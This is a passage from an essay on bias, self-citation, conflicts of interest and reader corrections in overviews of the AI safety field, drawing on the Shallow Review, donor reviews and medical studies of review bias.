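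A better test would use Arb's public list of candidate links. Someone could label the papers by funder, then ask specialists who hadn't seen the labels to judge which papers fit the scope rule. If the review included 60% of the grantees' papers but only 40% of other papers that the specialists judged equally relevant, screening would have favoured grantees. This test would still miss any bias in the search, because the list omits papers the team never collected.

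The 2024 edition gave the publicly announced funding for many agendas, so readers could also compare an agenda's funding with the space it received. According to *Methodology*, the team stopped collecting funding figures for 2025.

The acknowledgements raise a similar question, because at least 11 of the 34 people Arb thank by name also appear in the review as working on a listed agenda or at a listed company. Another person they thank wrote or co-wrote three of the four outputs under "mild optimisation", which is research on making AI systems settle for good enough results instead of pursuing a goal without limit.

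Asking researchers to check drafts was sensible, since the reviewers were not specialists in most of what they covered. But it can bias the coverage, because a researcher is more likely to notice that one of their own papers is missing than that a stranger's is. Arb also contacted people from most of the agendas that had no public output that year, in case the team had missed something. It could not do this for agendas that weren't on its list, so these checks mainly correct omissions in areas the reviewers already know.

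In one case, a reviewer's disclosed tie to a research group did not visibly protect the group's coverage. The 2023 edition's author often worked with the Alignment of Complex Systems group and gave an entry to its research on how language models interact. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* then listed that research among the work known to be inactive.

### Self-citation

Reviewers who cite their own papers may be promoting themselves, or they may have written papers that any good survey would include. No one seems to have published a measurement of self-citation in AI safety overviews.

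The simplest measure of self-citation is the share of references that have at least one author in common with the overview. If a survey cites 200 papers and its authors helped write 30 of them, the share is 15%. Whether that is too high depends on how often comparable surveys by other teams cite the same people. If 12% of the references in those surveys are to these authors' papers, the excess is three percentage points, or six papers. If only 3% are, the excess is 24 papers.

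Comparing the rate with the authors' share of all papers on the subject would be less informative, because that gives influential and trivial papers equal weight. Even a comparison with other surveys is imperfect if they copied references from the first.

A specialist's self-citation rate may be high for good reasons. In a new subfield, a few people may have written most of the papers, and they are also best able to survey it. Excluding their own work to look impartial would make the survey worse.

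The number of authors also affects the self-citation rate. A sole reviewer who has written ten relevant papers can cite at most ten of their own. The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors. If each had written ten relevant papers, none of them with another contributor, citing any of those 1,000 or more papers would count as self-citation. A high rate in a large consensus report may therefore mean only that its organisers invited many experts.

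A low self-citation rate doesn't rule out bias, since reviewers can favour colleagues, students or grantees without citing themselves. In the Shallow Review, the choice of advisers and of which researchers to search for probably affects coverage more than self-citation does. Readers can check an overview by removing its authors' own papers and seeing whether any topic loses most of its supporting papers. If one does, it's worth finding out whether anyone else considers that topic important.

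### Agenda papers used as surveys

Some papers both describe a field and argue for a particular research programme. One example is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. Its four main headings are robustness, monitoring (detecting hazards in models), alignment, and "external safety", which concerns the wider setting in which people use AI.

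These headings fit the authors' expertise. Hendrycks had led work on the corrupted-image benchmark and on other robustness methods, and Carlini was known for attacks on neural networks. But people usually work on problems because they think they are important, so we would expect authors' recommendations to match their interests even without self-promotion. Robustness is also prominent in overviews by people with different aims, including Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, although their search terms favoured it.

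An agenda paper doesn't have to be neutral, since its purpose is to describe the work its authors want others to do. Problems arise when readers treat it as a survey of the whole field. The 2021 review for donors recommended *Unsolved Problems*, among other overviews and agendas, to readers who were already convinced of the risk and wanted to contribute technically. Someone who read only *Unsolved Problems* would find no obvious place for agent foundations among its headings.

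The headings can also spread into overviews that look more neutral. Concordia AI, for example, based the categories in its database of Chinese research, which include robustness and monitoring, on Hendrycks's work. It could do so without sharing the priorities behind that work. Hendrycks's scheme was first used to suggest research problems, and it now also helps determine what counts as Chinese safety research.

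Authors don't always favour their own research or their institution's. In 2020 Andrew Critch, then at CHAI, published an essay rating research areas by their relevance to existential safety. CHAI specialised in learning people's values from their behaviour, but the donors' reviewer noted that Critch rated value learning as not very useful. The definition in *Safetywashing*, a paper produced at the Center for AI Safety, includes that organisation's test of weapons knowledge but excludes the ETHICS test, which two of the paper's authors had helped to create.

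### Evidence from medicine

Researchers in medicine can test for this kind of bias more directly, because many teams review the same question. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) did. The association remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for the reviews' quality, topic, year and peer-review status.

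Tobacco is an extreme case, but studies of drugs and medical devices have found a similar pattern. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Systematic Reviews* (Hansen et al., 2019) combined seven studies covering 411 reviews. Reviews with financial conflicts were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions (risk ratio 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11).

The bias may enter when reviewers interpret their findings. Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007) studied 124 meta-analyses (reviews that combine the numerical results of many trials) of blood pressure drugs. Of the 49 with financial ties to a single drug company, 55% had favourable results, but 92% had favourable conclusions. Such ties predicted favourable conclusions but not favourable results.

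The evidence is weaker for the kinds of document that most resemble AI safety surveys. Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) examined narrative reviews, in which experts choose and discuss literature without a strict protocol. Reviews with financial conflicts of interest were 1.2 times as likely to make favourable recommendations, but the confidence interval (0.97 to 1.49) is consistent with no difference. The team found only one study of professional interests, which covered 12 guidelines. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, which radiologists carry out, but the interval (0.92 to 4.77) is also consistent with no difference.

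All these studies are observational, so an association doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company may have sought out reviewers who already agreed with it. Which of these happened may not matter much to a reader deciding how far to trust a review.

The medical figures do not transfer directly to AI safety. A drug company profits when a review recommends its product, while a philanthropic funder earns nothing from a longer entry on its grantees, although it may want its choices to look successful. Researchers can also classify a drug review's conclusion as favourable or not. An overview of a field reflects hundreds of small decisions about what to include and how to describe it, and nobody has agreed on what unbiased coverage would look like.

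A comparison group would also be hard to find. Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field that most experienced reviewers have some connection with it or its grantees. People without such ties often come from other fields, such as AI ethics or safety engineering, and differ in what they know and value as well as in who pays them.

The finding that ties affected conclusions more than results is less reassuring for field overviews than for medicine. Someone writing a meta-analysis usually has a protocol that limits which trials to include, and other people can check the arithmetic. In a field overview, the selection is the main result, and no protocol constrains it when the criterion is whether something seems relevant. The closest medical parallel is probably the radiologists, whose interest lay in their own speciality, but the evidence for that case is also the thinnest.

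## How do people contest the way an overview represents them?

Researchers who object to an overview usually say that it left out their work, described it wrongly or misjudged its relevance. Many AI safety overviews are posted on forums, so most objections appear in the comments, often by invitation. Gavin Leech wrote in the 2023 Shallow Review that he expected it to contain more than ten inaccurate claims and that "shouting at us is encouraged". In 2025, Arb Research promised to fix any big omissions or errors that readers found.

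### Work left out

A commenter on the 2021 edition of the annual review for donors asked why neither it nor the 2020 edition had mentioned infra-Bayesianism. This theory of imprecise probability, associated mainly with Vanessa Kosoy, is meant for agents that can't hold a complete model of the world, since that model would have to include the agent itself. MIRI had named Kosoy's work as some of its most interesting public research of 2020.

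The reviewer replied that the work did seem to be affiliated with MIRI, so perhaps it belonged in the review, and offered to add it if there was time. The reply suggests that the review's structure contributed to the omission. The review covers the field one organisation at a time, so a reviewer can easily miss one person's project if they don't know which organisation it belongs to.

Later overviews did cover infra-Bayesianism. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) gave it a long section. One commenter made almost the opposite complaint, that the overview covered DeepMind's alignment team of more than 20 people in slightly less detail than infra-Bayesianism, which was largely one person's work. By 2025, Kosoy's wider research programme had its own entry in the Shallow Review, and Arb Research thanked Kosoy for helping with it.

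### Work described wrongly

AE Studio is a consultancy with more than 160 staff that uses its profits to fund alignment research it considers neglected. The 2025 Shallow Review listed three of its papers under invented titles. The commenter who reported this also said that the entry listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which didn't seem to exist. Its link contained the words "example-critique", and the commenter concluded that a language model had produced the critique as a placeholder.

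The invented critique was the more serious error. The other links led to the real papers, but a reader who only skimmed the list would have believed that somebody had published an attack on AE Studio's approach.

The commenter supplied the group's real outputs. By February 2026, the entry on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, listed three real papers, with their authors, and no longer included the critique. It has no correction notice, so someone who remembers the critique can't learn from the entry that it never existed.

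The commenter also wondered how many other entries had the same problem, which is harder to settle. Another reader asked how much AI had helped with the post. The team replied that it had written the review entirely itself, and pointed to its notes on how it used language models. Those notes say it used models to filter and sort papers. Neither task would produce an imaginary critique, so a model had probably also filled in part of this entry.

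Reviewers may correct a plain mistake but leave a misleading summary alone. The 2021 review for donors originally said that some of the researchers behind TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, worked at Open Philanthropy. The reviewer corrected this after a commenter pointed out that they worked at OpenAI. One of the researchers also explained that all the paper's results relied on people's judgements of what was true, and that the team had shown only that GPT-3 could be a fairly reliable substitute under certain conditions. The review still says that the team used GPT-3 to evaluate the answers, without this qualification, perhaps because the researcher had called the point a minor clarification.

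Leech made at least one correction visible in the 2023 review. An edit note on manual reverse engineering of neural networks calls the work "alive and well" and cites three examples, which implies that an earlier version had described this research as inactive.

### Work whose relevance is unclear

Ought developed Elicit, an AI research assistant. Elicit could easily look like an ordinary product, so one of Ought's co-founders explained its connection with alignment in a comment on the 2021 review for donors.

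The first reason was that Elicit tested a way of training AI. Developers can train a system end to end, rewarding it for the final result, or they can break a large task into smaller ones. Elicit broke up tasks such as answering a scientific question from the literature. Ought thought this might be a safer way to build powerful AI, if it could perform as well as end-to-end training. Ought had previously studied the idea with human participants, and could now use language models to try it in a real product.

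The co-founder's second reason was that AI may become good at persuasion and at pursuing easily measured goals before it becomes good at research and policy advice, where success is harder to measure. A tool that made AI better at research and policy advice could help people manage the risks from the other abilities.

An argument like this one is harder for a reviewer to check than a paper's title, and the person making it has an interest in the answer. Thomas and Eli dealt with this well in their own overview by summarising both of Ought's reasons, disclosing that Eli used to work at Ought, and giving Eli's opinion separately.

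Eli was fairly optimistic about using AI to help alignment researchers, but thought that Ought advertised Elicit too broadly. Eli was much less optimistic about the training method. To prevent a catastrophe, the method would have to compete with end-to-end training (10%), make systems substantially safer (3% if the first condition held), and, through Ought's influence, reach whoever builds AGI (1% if both held). Multiplying these gives 0.003%. A commenter objected that the last condition applies to all alignment research, because even researchers inside DeepMind have to persuade their colleagues to use their work.

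In 2023 Leech quoted Thomas and Eli's summary of the two reasons in the Shallow Review's entry, although by then most of Ought's former staff had moved to a new organisation. So an organisation's account of itself can pass from one overview to the next. The comment may not have started this, since Ought had made the same case elsewhere and Eli had first-hand knowledge of it.

### What comments changed in the 2022 overview

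Thomas and Eli were counting on corrections, and cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one. They didn't promise to act on comments, but they made many changes.

| Objection | Result |
|---|---|
| The overview leaves out academic groups, including David Krueger's at Cambridge | Sections on Krueger and three other academics, and a warning that few academics are covered |
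| It has little on DeepMind's alignment work | A list of projects, a link to a fuller one by a DeepMind researcher, and an estimate of 20–25 staff |
| It leaves out the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) | A section copied from a board member's comment |
| It describes the Center for AI Safety inaccurately | A slightly rewritten section |
| It wrongly ties the Cooperative AI Foundation to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and "foundational game theory research" doesn't describe CLR's scope | A note on both organisations, but the summary table still uses the phrase for CLR |
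| It credits a recent research programme with an older insight about what reward does in training | An acknowledgement that the insight isn't new |
| It doesn't show how large each group is | A table column with staff numbers and, for most groups, a starting date |

This is a good record for two people who had spent about 75 hours on the original. Comments also added information that no literature search could have found. The DeepMind researcher's list included interpretability work the company had not yet published, so comments can partly make up for undisclosed research when insiders are free to talk.

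The FAR section shows a drawback of working this way. Although Thomas and Eli say where the text came from, and Eli adds some doubts about FAR's projects, FAR wrote most of its own entry, including a claim that demand for its support already shows "product-market fit".

Corrections also depend on how long the reviewers stay interested. Thomas and Eli's last recorded update is from 2022. Readers later asked for a new version, one of them after almost two years, while others kept sending the post to newcomers.

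### Who is unlikely to complain?

Most of the objections in the table came from people defending their own organisation. They read the forum, knew its conventions and expected the reviewers to listen. People without these advantages may never see an overview that leaves them out.

Krueger's complaint gives some evidence of this. In it he also named seven other academics, describing four as somewhat connected to the forum's community and three as perhaps less so. Three of the four more connected academics now have their own sections in the overview, but none of the three less connected ones does. So the better-connected academics benefited most, even though Krueger complained on behalf of academics in general. Seven people are too few to prove much, and the less connected researchers may also do less work on catastrophic risk.

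After the complaint, Thomas spent about two hours reading academics' papers and websites. He found the work fairly quick to summarise, but it was hard to work out why the researchers were doing it. Thomas and Eli had invited academics to submit their own descriptions, but another commenter thought academics would probably find it frustrating to explain work they had already published. The commenter also pointed out that all the academics under discussion had more than 1,000 citations, and half had more than 10,000. Researchers like these already have an audience and lose little if a forum post ignores them, so their silence doesn't show that they consider the overview accurate.

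An unknown researcher has more to gain from a mention, but may not feel entitled to ask for one. Language is another barrier. Safety researchers not named in the 2025 Shallow Review's section on China would have had to find the post and object in English. One commenter did bring up that section, but only to add that a DeepSeek model had apparently reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition. AI ethics researchers have mostly objected in journals and policy articles, where they dispute the field's boundary rather than their entry in a particular list.

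People also have little reason to report errors that flatter them. Almost all the complaints described here asked for more coverage or a better description. One exception is FOCAL, a research group that works on game theory for AI. Its entry in the 2023 Shallow Review includes a critique, submitted by the group itself, that its plan is "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

Checking a random sample of an overview's entries could show how many errors remain, which comments alone can't. Suppose someone verified a random tenth of the entries and found ten errors about groups that are active on the forum and ten about other groups. If commenters had already reported four of the first ten and none of the second, they would be catching about 40% of errors about the active groups and few or none of the rest. For a review with 70 agendas, such a check would take a few days and give readers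 a much better idea of how far to trust undisputed entries.

### Other ways to correct an overview

Reviewers can fix mistakes before publication by asking researchers to check a draft. Early objections can also change an overview's scope. Leech originally wanted the 2023 review to cover only alignment, but widened it to technical AGI safety after people pointed out that the narrower scope would exclude most of the work, including evaluations and much of interpretability.

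Asking researchers to check a draft helps only with the entries they review. Arb consulted dozens of researchers in 2025, but it doesn't thank by name anyone listed in the AE Studio entry. Emailing the group would probably have exposed the invented titles. The simplest improvement would be to send every entry to at least one person named in it and mark the entries for which nobody replied.

If an overview appears in a journal, a reader can take the more formal route of writing to the editor, who may ask the overview's authors to respond and then publish the exchange or a correction. This creates a permanent record, and an editor can press authors who would rather ignore the problem. But the process is slow, and editors are unlikely to publish a letter about a wrong staff estimate. It is also unavailable for most of the overviews that prompted the complaints above, because they have no editor.

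When an overview's data is public, people can publish their own version without the reviewers' agreement. Arb Research released a spreadsheet of the 2025 review's agendas and papers, along with the code that processed them. Someone who thinks misuse belongs in technical safety could add the relevant rejected papers and publish a different version. This works well for disputes about categories, where the two sides may never agree. But reusing the data doesn't restore work the search missed, and it may copy false descriptions that nobody has noticed. Later corrections to the original won't automatically reach the copy.
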